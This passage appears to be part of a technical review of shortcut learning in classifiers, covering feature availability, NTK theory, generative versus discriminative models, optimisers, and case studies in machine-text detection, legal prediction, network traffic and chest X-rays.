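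None of these proofs covers deep networks trained with repeated passes over a fixed set of real images or texts. The evidence for those networks is experimental, and it supports the claim that training settles on a few features better than it supports any one explanation of why. When a network trained on CelebA fails on blond men, for example, gradient starvation, a preference for simple features and memorised noise could each be responsible, and average and worst-group accuracy are not enough to determine which.

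## Which features win, and does the kind or size of model matter?

The accounts of training all describe an advantage that one feature has over another, whether as strength, simplicity, or the size of the numbers that carry the feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) grouped these advantages under the name availability and varied it separately from predictivity. Pezeshki and colleagues define gradient starvation using a measure of strength that combines availability and predictivity.

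### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could set both properties. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut feature and one for the core feature. The generator turns them into an input as follows:

- The label *y* is +1 or −1, with equally many of each.
- The hidden numbers come from normal distributions with variance 1, centred on *y*μₛ for the shortcut and *y*μ_c for the core feature. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.
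- Each number scales its own random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. A factor α, the amplification, makes this contribution larger or smaller.
- A random network may then scramble the contribution. Its number of layers, η, is the feature's nesting.
- The input is the sum of the two contributions.

Predictivity is the probability that the sign of the hidden number matches the label. It depends only on μ, so amplification and nesting don't change it. A μ of 1.28 gives 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. Amplification imitates a feature that occurs many times in the input or varies over a wide range, and nesting imitates a feature that takes several steps of processing to recover.

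Even an optimal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. If the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, the optimal classifier weights the core feature about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as a trained network's reliance score minus the optimal classifier's. They calculated the score by testing each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers. It ranges from −1 (decisions follow only the core feature) to +1 (decisions follow only the shortcut).

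When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. In one series of tests, where the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times relative to the core feature, the bias toward the shortcut grew as the researchers added layers. Networks with nonlinear units were more biased than a linear network trained on the same data. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

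Hermann and colleagues' linear networks had only a small bias, while Puli and colleagues' linear classifier relied heavily on an enlarged shortcut, probably because the data differed. Hermann and colleagues' classes overlap, so no linear classifier fits every example and the loss has a single best solution. Amplifying a feature 64 times then only makes its best weight 64 times smaller. Many solutions fit Puli and colleagues' training data perfectly, so the preference for small weights could affect which one the classifier learned.

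Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of their result for very wide two-layer networks, using the neural tangent kernel approximation. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their availability. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of availability and μ. By this rule, it favours a shortcut that is right 60% of the time over a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about five times as available. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time needs to be only 1.24 times as available. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler function and assumes little spread within each class, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for the exact threshold. Fazla and Hashemi derived a condition of similar form for early training.

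In pictures, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network preferred the larger shape even when that shape predicted the label less well. They then trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds, holding the bird's predictivity at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures with mismatched birds and backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy again.

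### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) calculates availability from the network and the data instead of setting it by hand. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data. The network learns each pattern independently, at a speed determined by the pattern's eigenvalue λ. With squared-error loss, the unlearned part of a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is now the learning rate and *t* is time. By the time a network has learned 99% of one pattern, it has learned only 37% of another with a tenth of the eigenvalue.

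Lim and colleagues apply this to a linear network and clustered data. The eigenvalue for a cluster grows with the cluster's share of the examples and with the squared distance of its centre from the origin. Examples with the shortcut form the largest clusters, so the shortcut corresponds to the largest eigenvalues and the network learns it first.

The advantage persists after training has converged, but its size depends on how much examples vary within clusters as well as on how many examples each cluster has. If the cluster centres lie at right angles, the final weight on a cluster's direction is π*r* / (*V* + π*r*²), up to a sign, where π is the cluster's share of the data, *r* is the distance of its centre from the origin, and *V* is the average variance within clusters. For example, if a majority cluster has 47.5% of the data and a minority cluster has 2.5%, both with *r* = 1, the weights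 are 0.83 and 0.20 when *V* is 0.1. When *V* is 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.96, so the imbalance almost disappears.

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a penalty on large outputs as a remedy for shortcut learning. Lim and colleagues prove that as this penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces. That boundary still favours the larger clusters, so the penalty is a limited remedy, and the preference for maximum margins cannot be the only cause of this bias.

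For real networks, the researchers score how closely a set of labels matches the top eigenfunctions. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA. However, the researchers had chosen those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, which accounts for some of the agreement. In a cleaner test, they placed a patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits and enlarged it from 1 pixel to 49, and the patch's availability score rose with its size. The score can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

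### A strength score for text features

In August 2026, researchers estimated the availability of features in text by training classifiers on data in which two features always predicted the same class. They then tested the classifiers on passages in which the features predicted different classes. Both features predicted the training labels perfectly, so predictivity could not explain which one a classifier used. For example, one class might be computer code with Spanish text and the other English prose. The classifier's labels for Spanish prose and English code then show whether it learned the language or the type of text.

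The study covered 37 features with two values each. They ranged from language, capital letters and a planted random string to emotional tone, lying and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim). The features formed 663 workable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair in both orientations, such as Spanish code against English prose and English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages and another checked that each had the intended features.

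The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, in two ways. Fine-tuning updated all the model's weights so that it answered with a class label. Probing left the model unchanged and fitted a linear classifier to its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a passage.

The researchers measured how strongly each classifier favoured one feature over the other, in log-odds averaged over the two kinds of conflicting passage. They then gave each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores matched the measured result as closely as possible. To test the scores, they left out one pair at a time, fitted the scores to the rest and predicted the missing result. The researchers predicted the correct winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat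 a third, the first also beat the third in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes.

Features that appear throughout a passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies would therefore tend to learn almost any other feature that happened to accompany the lies in its training data.

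A short calculation explains much of the ranking for probes. Suppose one feature shifts the average activations by +*u* or −*u*, and the other by +*v* or −*v*. The two training classes then have averages of *u* + *v* and −*u* − *v*, so the probe measures position along the direction *u* + *v*. On a passage where the features conflict, with average *u* − *v*, the score is (*u* − *v*) · (*u* + *v*) = |*u*|² − |*v*|², so the feature that shifts the activations further wins. Fine-tuning followed this rule less closely, and planted strings did better than their effect on the activations would predict.

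Naming the intended feature in the prompt moved fine-tuned classifiers towards that feature in the large majority of cases. One such instruction was to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. Probes barely moved, although the model had processed the same instruction before the passage. Exaggerating the weaker feature, such as by making every sentence a blatant lie, shifted fine-tuned classifiers by about 3.7 units of log-odds on average and probes by 0.22. Even a shift of 3.7 was too small to change the result when the other feature clearly dominated, since the margin in those cases was 10 to 30.

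Training on counterexamples helped more. The researchers added one of the two conflicting combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other. It followed the weaker feature in 69% of cases, but consistently failed to do so when the features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviour such as lying.

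A single score does not fully predict which feature wins. Reversing which values occurred together sometimes changed the winner. For example, a fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy, but confidence when they were sad. The researchers could not explain why the winner changed. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same label. Probes and fine-tuning also agreed less closely with six features and six classes than with two of each.

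People designed the experiments, but AI systems did most of the coding, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, and put the chance that the overall account was correct at about 80%. They were most concerned about the generated passages, which they had only spot-checked. The probe results were almost identical in four other models from three families, which gives the basic ranking some further support.

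### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

All of these classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn which label goes with a given input. A generative classifier instead learns what the inputs of each class look like. It estimates the probability *p*(*x* | *y*) of the input under each label, multiplies it by how common the label is, and chooses the label with the highest result. Because it has to model every part of the input, it cannot stop learning once it has found one feature that predicts the label.

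In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea on five datasets. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. The classifier adds noise to an image and chooses the label that lets the model remove the noise best. For text, they trained a language model with the label before each passage, then chose the label that made the passage most probable.

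The generative classifiers outperformed every discriminative method in the comparison on the hardest groups or on data from new sources. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for standard training. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 78.3%. Li and colleagues also measured how strongly individual examples affected the weights during training on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. The influence of majority examples quickly vanished in the discriminative model, as gradient starvation predicts, but not in the generative model.

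Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They generated data with a core feature, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and noise. They then compared an ordinary discriminative network of 17,410 weights with a generative network of 18,440, using the same optimiser, batch size and stopping rule. The discriminative network had higher average and worst-group accuracy at every training-set size. Adding noise inputs reduced the generative network's accuracy almost to chance. They found the same result with a pair of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

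Kasa and colleagues also tested classifiers on film reviews that a language model had rewritten in Generation Z slang or Shakespearean style. In the most extreme version, 90% of positive reviews were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. In the test set, styles were assigned at random. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of sentiment and style was about 27% for BERT, a discriminative language model, and close to zero for a generative classifier built on GPT-2. The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both. That figure must come from other data, because the four groups in the test set are roughly equal in size, and a classifier that fails completely on one of them cannot exceed 75%.

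Both teams also used CivilComments, and both trained their models from scratch. The models from Kasa and colleagues in this table have about 120 million weights.

| Study | Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discriminative | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Models the text, then predicts the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |
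| Kasa and colleagues | Discriminative (BERT) | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| Kasa and colleagues | Models the text, then predicts the label (GPT-2) | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Kasa and colleagues | Generative (GPT-2) | 90.0% | 36.7% |

Some of the conflict may come from where each classifier sets its threshold for calling a comment toxic. Most comments are harmless, so a classifier that flags more of them will do better on toxic comments and worse overall, even if it has learned the same features. Li and colleagues' generative classifier showed this pattern, gaining 26 points on the worst group but losing almost 12 on average. They selected models by accuracy averaged equally over the classes, whereas Kasa and colleagues used a measure that gives more weight to the larger class. However, Li and colleagues also found that, across many training runs, generative classifiers had better worst-group accuracy than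 discriminative ones relative to their average accuracy. Comparing the classifiers at the same false positive rate would be a more direct test.

The smallest generative model in Kasa and colleagues' comparison had not learned the task, so its score of zero on the worst group provides little evidence about shortcuts. Its average accuracy of 88.6% and its other scores are exactly what a classifier would get by giving every comment the majority label.

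Li and colleagues' experiments on artificial data suggest a second reason. They compared two linear methods, logistic regression (discriminative) and linear discriminant analysis (generative). The generative method made almost no use of the shortcut when the core feature varied little within each class. When they raised the core feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, the discriminative method did better on both familiar and shifted data. They concluded that generative classifiers tend to rely on features that indicate the label consistently, and that neither approach is better in general.

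Noise had opposite effects in the two studies, perhaps because the amounts of data differed. To map which method wins, Li and colleagues used 32 training examples with 1,024 inputs each. With so few examples and so many inputs, a discriminative classifier can easily memorise minority examples through noise, as in Puli and colleagues' theorem, and more noise favoured the generative method. Kasa and colleagues used at most 64 noise inputs, which leaves less room to memorise. They also object that linear discriminant analysis has an advantage over a method that has to search for its solution step by step, because it has an exact solution suited to Gaussian data.

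The quality of the generative model may matter most. With an exact model, a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time shifts the log-odds by only log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and a clear core feature can outweigh it. A poor model may count the same evidence repeatedly, for example by treating every Shakespearean word as a new sign that the review is negative. Neither team tested this explanation, and until someone does, developers have no good reason to assume that generative classifiers are safe from shortcuts, particularly for text.

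### Optimisers and learning rates

The training algorithm can change which feature wins, even with the same data and network. *To Use or not to Use Muon* shows why SGD and Muon differ. SGD takes larger steps in directions where the signal is strong, so in a simplified linear network it learns a feature of strength *s* in time proportional to 1/*s*. Muon rescales each update to the same size in every direction, and a simplified version of it takes time proportional to √*s*. SGD therefore takes four times as long to learn a feature that is a quarter as strong as another. The simplified Muon takes half as long, because it learns both features at the same rate and the weaker one has a smaller value to reach.

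In the experiment with digits and a misleading pixel, the researchers also tested images whose pixel pointed to a different digit. At the standard brightness, the SGD-trained network followed the digit more often, and the Muon-trained network followed the pixel more often. A linear probe could recover both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so the optimiser changed how much each feature counted in the decision, not whether the network learned it. Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks, also did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint and better when it was bright. The network had only two convolutional layers, so the result may not carry over to large models.

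Findings conflict on whether a higher learning rate, which makes each training step larger, reduces reliance on shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that it does, and attributed part of the effect to minority examples that the network confidently gets wrong. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, planted shortcuts in images and found that convolutional networks relied on them less at low learning rates. The 2025 paper's explanation depends on minority examples, so it would not apply if a planted shortcut matched every training label.

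### Architecture, scale and pretraining

Suhail and colleagues also compared architectures and found that vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, made almost no use of the real content of the images when a shortcut was present. The effect was strongest in versions without information about each patch's position.

Larger networks are not reliably more accurate on tests of shortcut learning. Li and colleagues increased their discriminative image classifier from 50 layers to 152 without improving its accuracy on Waterbirds. In Kasa and colleagues' tests on CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 38.1% with 3.3 million weights, 43.3% with 30 million and 42.2% with 120 million. A BERT of similar size to the largest, but pretrained on a large body of general text, reached 44.8%. The pretrained version of the generative GPT-2 classifier did slightly worse than the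 large version trained from scratch, at 32.8% compared with 36.7%.

The kind of pretraining matters, however. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design but more extensive pretraining. They fine-tuned both models on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, and tested ten surface patterns that correlated with the labels. For each pattern, a language model rewrote examples to remove it while keeping the relationship between the sentences the same. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. The patterns associated with contradiction did not affect RoBERTa.

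Pretraining on data without the shortcut may help in images too. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that when the layers that extract features had learned from clean data, the final layers were more likely to use core features. However, the error rate was higher on datasets in which the shortcut always accompanied the label. Pretraining does not guarantee a benefit, since Lim and colleagues found shortcut labels more available than the true ones in a ResNet-18 that had been pretrained.

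In the recent feature-strength study of large language models, feature rankings from fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-weight model had a correlation of 0.82 with those from a 32-billion-weight model, so size changed the order only moderately. In a 27-billion-weight model, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmful advice gained most, but lying and sycophancy generally remained weak. Naming the intended feature worked well at that size, even for lying.

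The researchers also tried prompting the small model with labelled examples instead of training it. The ranking was similar, with a correlation of about 0.63 over 32 pairs, but the preferences were about one-sixth as strong and the model could barely do the task. So prompting does not remove the competition between features when the examples leave the task ambiguous. It is still unknown how strongly this competition affects much larger models, or models given a clear task description and no examples.

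## What does a classifier dominated by a few features look like in practice?

In the recent feature-strength study, features that run through a whole passage were among the strongest. Layout also runs through a whole passage, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) found in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that layout alone was enough to almost perfectly solve several benchmarks for detecting machine-written text.

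### Telling human from machine by line breaks

Detectors of machine-written text score very high on published benchmarks. The paper that introduced GPABench2, a collection of research abstracts, reported more than 99.9% accuracy on abstracts written entirely by GPT. Voznyuk and Grabovoy doubted such figures because language models had improved over the same period, which should have made their text harder to detect.

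They examined ten sets of scientific documents from six published resources. Each set mixes human-written documents with ones a machine wrote from only a title or a prompt. They first trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as average word length and the rates of punctuation marks, digits and line breaks. No feature identified any word, so this "surface probe" had no access to what a text was about.

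The probe's macro-F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall averaged over the classes, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. On the three sets of abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, the probe scored at least 0.951, while the best of three established detection methods reached only 0.868.

The probe relied mostly on four formatting features: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. These features alone separated the classes in the three arXiv sets with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.943 to 0.997. When the researchers converted every document to one plain format, the probe's AUC fell by 0.199 to 0.268 on these three sets and by at most 0.027 on the other seven.

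The cause was the way the abstracts were collected. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, and their median line is 76 characters long, which fits the old convention of limiting lines to 80 columns. The machine abstracts came from the models' APIs as unbroken blocks, with a median line of about 480 characters. In two of the sets, M4 and SemEval-2024, every human abstract contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. Checking only for a double space therefore classifies the SemEval-2024 abstracts with 99% accuracy.

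The fault spread because benchmarks build on one another. The SemEval-2024 dataset started from M4, and the COLING-2025 dataset added text from newer models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Each reused human documents from its predecessor. By COLING-2025, the human and machine texts no longer differed in double spaces, but 90.6% of the human abstracts still contained a line break, compared with 26.3% of the machine ones.

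By contrast, formatting barely separates the classes in GPABench2 and CHEAT, another collection of abstracts (AUC 0.52 to 0.55), yet a simple classifier based on word counts scores at least 0.99. The human and machine abstracts differ in average word length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard as a real difference in style and so a legitimate signal. That signal may still be fragile, because all the machine text in both collections comes from ChatGPT and another model may write differently.

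### A cue that one network can see and another cannot

A tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces before a language model receives it. RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves repeated spaces and line breaks. DeBERTa-v3's tokenizer merges repeated spaces and discards line breaks, so an abstract yields the same pieces before and after reformatting. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both models on the arXiv sets and compared them with the surface probe.

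| arXiv set | Probe, original layout | Probe, plain format | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

RoBERTa performed like the probe with access to layout, and DeBERTa like the probe without it. The cue is equally predictive for both models, but it is highly available to RoBERTa and unavailable to DeBERTa. A leaderboard ranking the two models on these sets would mostly compare their tokenizers. Some of the gap may have other causes, since DeBERTa also scored well below the original competition winners and might have improved with better tuning.

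Although DeBERTa had no access to the shortcut, it did no better than RoBERTa on benchmarks outside its training data. Averaged over all ten training sets, DeBERTa scored 0.649 on these benchmarks and RoBERTa scored 0.662.

### Changing the layout and nothing else

The probe shows that the data contain a cue, but not that any particular detector relies on it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy built a counterfactual test to check for that reliance. They strip a machine-written document of its layout, then give it the layout of human documents from the same set. They draw line lengths from the human distribution and use double spaces, curly quotation marks and dashes at the human rates. A program checks that the letters and digits are unchanged.

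Any disturbance of the formatting might change some decisions, so the test also needs a placebo. This is the same edit with the layout of machine documents in place of the human layout. The Artifact Reliance Score (ARS) is the share of correct decisions that the edit reverses:

ARS = (1/|*T*|) Σ **1**[*D*(impose(*x*; θ_H)) = human]

ARS_placebo = (1/|*T*|) Σ **1**[*D*(impose(*x*; θ_M)) = human]

ARS_net = ARS − ARS_placebo

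*T* is the set of machine documents that the detector correctly flags, and the sums are over every document *x* in *T*. *D* is the detector's decision, θ_H and θ_M are the human and machine layouts, and **1**[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

This score can be unreliable when a detector flags few machine documents, because those may be the ones whose layout looks most machine-like, so a human layout changes them most. The researchers therefore prefer to measure the average fall in the detector's machine score across all machine documents, flagged or not, minus the fall under the placebo.

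They tested three public detectors, none of which had trained on these benchmarks. The first came out with HC3, a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers. OpenAI built the second for text from GPT-2, a model from 2019. The developers of the third, RADAR, trained it against a program that paraphrases text to escape detection. These are the averages over the three arXiv sets:

| Detector | Machine abstracts flagged | Net share of correct decisions reversed | Net fall in machine score |
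|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 detector | 37.6% | 48.5% | 0.225 |
| GPT-2 detector | 43.7% | 30.7% | 0.132 |
| RADAR | 27.4% | 11.5% | −0.004 |

On M4, the HC3 detector flagged 183 of 500 machine abstracts, and the human layout reversed about 106 more of those decisions than the placebo did. Across the three sets, the net share of reversals ranged from 42% to 58%, and the score fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The paper's abstract gives the 0.20 to 0.27 range as the share of reversed decisions. Counting reversals matters because some of RADAR's decisions flipped although its average score did not move.

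IDMGSP, a collection of paper introductions, served as a control because its cue is reversed, with line breaks in 24% of the machine texts and none of the human ones. If the HC3 detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, the machine layout should reverse more of its correct decisions than the human layout. As predicted, the machine layout reversed 41.8% of them and the human layout 7.9%, for a net score of −33.9%. Selecting the flagged documents could only have biased the score upwards, so this bias cannot explain a negative score.

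The detectors treat wrapped lines as evidence of a human author, but not unwrapped lines as evidence of a machine. Giving human documents the machine layout reversed at most 2% of any detector's correct decisions. The practical risk here is therefore that a machine-written abstract escapes detection because someone pasted it with line breaks.

### What happened on other benchmarks

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on the other nine, leaving out test documents that nearly duplicated a training document. After training on an arXiv set, it scored 0.995 to 0.997 on new abstracts from the same set and 0.333 on every one of four benchmarks without the formatting cue. A detector that gives every document in a balanced test set the same label also scores 0.333. That label has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.667. The other label's F1 is zero,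 and the average of the two is 0.333.

Converting all text to the plain format before training lowered RoBERTa's scores within the arXiv sets by 0.225 on average, but it raised the arXiv-trained detectors' average score on the four clean benchmarks from 0.333 to 0.652. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the retrained detectors were still poor. The gain was 0.411 after training on COLING-2025 but only 0.197 after training on M4. Scores for sets without a formatting cue hardly changed (CHEAT went from 0.958 to 0.964), which indicates that the gain came from removing the cue rather than from a general benefit of plain text.

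Reweighting the training examples also failed as a repair. The researchers gave each example a weight of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the surface probe's confidence in the correct label, so that training would concentrate on examples whose labels were hard to predict from surface features. In the arXiv sets *p* was about 0.99 for almost every document, which left almost nothing to learn from. On SemEval-2024, both RoBERTa and DeBERTa gave every document the same label. Averaged over all ten sets, reweighted RoBERTa scored 0.836 on familiar data and 0.657 on other benchmarks, compared with 0.907 and 0.692 for normalising the format alone. Reweighting did help slightly where the probe was less certain. Methods that rely on a minority group need that group to be large enough, and a cue that is right 99% of the time leaves very few exceptions.

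Sets that the probe solved more easily did not produce detectors that generalised worse. Across the ten sets, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the drop in performance on other benchmarks was −0.16, indistinguishable from zero. Averaging may have hidden some of the drop, because a detector trained on one arXiv set is also tested on the other two, where line breaks are still a useful cue. Detectors trained on clean sets can also fail for other reasons, such as having seen only ChatGPT's style. The probe's score did predict how strongly the HC3 detector relied on layout (a correlation of 0.94), although ten sets are too few for a precise estimate.

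The audit covers only English scientific text, and the detectors are several years old, so the figures do not apply to the detectors that companies sell now. But the cause, an automated process that formats one class differently from the other, could affect any benchmark that pairs collected human text with newly generated text.

### Judgments that give away their own outcome

The cue in the detection benchmarks came from where each class was collected, but a cue can also come from when a text was written. Researchers who try to forecast court rulings rarely have the documents the parties file before the ruling, so they train on published judgments, which were written after the result was known.

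In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. A classifier predicted whether the claimant won, lost or received some other ruling. Its input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 words or word fragments long. Language models had extracted both from the judgment. The models were instructed to leave the outcome out of the summaries, but experts still found hints of it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

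The best classifier reached a macro-F1 of 62.27 out of 100, and legal experts given the same input scored about 51. All but one of the standard classifiers, including one built on a neural sentence encoder, did better on the claims with hints. The exception used only single words, whereas hints such as "claimant failed to" contain several.

The best classifier was a linear model that used 5,000 three-word phrases. Watson and colleagues used a language model to pick out 200 phrases that revealed the outcome, then removed or isolated them.

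| Phrases in training | Phrases in testing | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 revealing ones | Only the 200 revealing ones | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | Without the 200 | 60.85 |
| Without the 200 | Without the 200 | 61.62 |

So 4% of the phrases were enough to achieve most of the score. (Predicting a loss every time would score about 22 on claims with the dataset's overall mix of outcomes.) Yet removing those phrases lowered the score by less than 1.5 points. The other 4,800 phrases evidently carried much of the same information, so this classifier used the revealing phrases but did not depend on them the way RoBERTa depended on line breaks.

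Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable as training data if researchers audit them. That is true only if the remaining phrases don't reveal the outcome, which is uncertain. When two legal experts checked a sample of 30 phrases, they agreed with each other on 73% of them. One expert agreed with the language model on 67%, and the other on 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which a claimant would know before the hearing. The list therefore probably includes legitimate phrases and misses some revealing ones. The removal experiments also provide no direct evidence about neural networks, which can detect cues that don't appear as fixed phrases.

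### Addresses and counters in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the contents of network traffic, so a classifier that has to identify an app or a piece of malware works largely from packet headers and timing. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, searched 19 public datasets for header fields that might act as shortcuts. They scored each field by its adjusted mutual information with the label:

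AMI = (*I* − E[*I*]) / (max{*H*(field), *H*(label)} − E[*I*])

*I* is how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, *H* is the total uncertainty in the field or the label, and E[*I*] is the expected value of *I* if the labels were shuffled at random. The correction is necessary because a field with thousands of different values will partly match the labels by chance. A score of 1 means that the field and the label determine each other, and 0 means that they match no better than chance.

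Wang and colleagues sorted the high-scoring fields into three kinds:

- Identifiers, such as network addresses, port numbers and server names, can reveal the label directly. Dataset builders often use them to assign the labels in the first place.
- Absolute counters, such as timestamps and sequence numbers, share their leading digits throughout a session, so they can identify the session instead of the app. The differences between successive values are more meaningful, because they reflect packet length and timing.
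- Fields that depend on the environment say more about the network than about the app. The TCP window size, which states how much data a device is ready to receive, is one example. For the same apps, its distribution changed far more between a fast network and a slow, unreliable one than the distribution of packet lengths did (a divergence of 2.36 compared with 0.06).

They then measured the accuracy of NetMamba, a pretrained neural network, with some of these fields altered. Randomising addresses and ports lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 78.2% on a dataset of VPN traffic and from 39.1% to 25.5% on ransomware, but by less than one percentage point on another malware dataset. On traffic from the Surfshark VPN, setting the sequence counters to zero lowered NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7%. A decision tree lost only about one point on the same data, so which fields matter depends on the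 model as well as the dataset.

This is weaker evidence of harm than the detector audit provides. Most of the drops were small, and some alterations raised accuracy. The training and test data always came from the same dataset, so the results don't show how the classifiers would perform on a new network. The ranking is also based on one field at a time, so it can miss a shortcut made of several fields, as can the word counts that Schwartz and Stanovsky criticised. Wang and colleagues do not recommend deleting every suspicious field, because an address may be a good feature in an industrial network with fixed addresses.

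### X-rays that identify the hospital

The best-known cases are older and come from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

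At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases but only a fifth of the other X-rays. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both. Knowing the hospital can't help distinguish between X-rays from the same hospital, and there the network trained to detect pneumonia had an AUC of only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) or 0.733 (NIH).

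The classifier could identify an X-ray's source partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, about 36 of an image's 49 regions, on average, were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues also tested the cause directly by assembling five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sources.

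| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the network scored on new X-rays from the same hospitals and the worse it tended to score on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern was the same whichever training hospital had the higher rate of pneumonia.

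An extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so every difference between the collections matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a classifier in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays, largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Its AUC fell from 0.992 on held-out images to 0.76 on images from Spain, a loss of about half its advantage over chance. When they trained on the Spanish images instead, where positives and negatives came from the same region, the AUC fell further, from 0.995 to 0.70.

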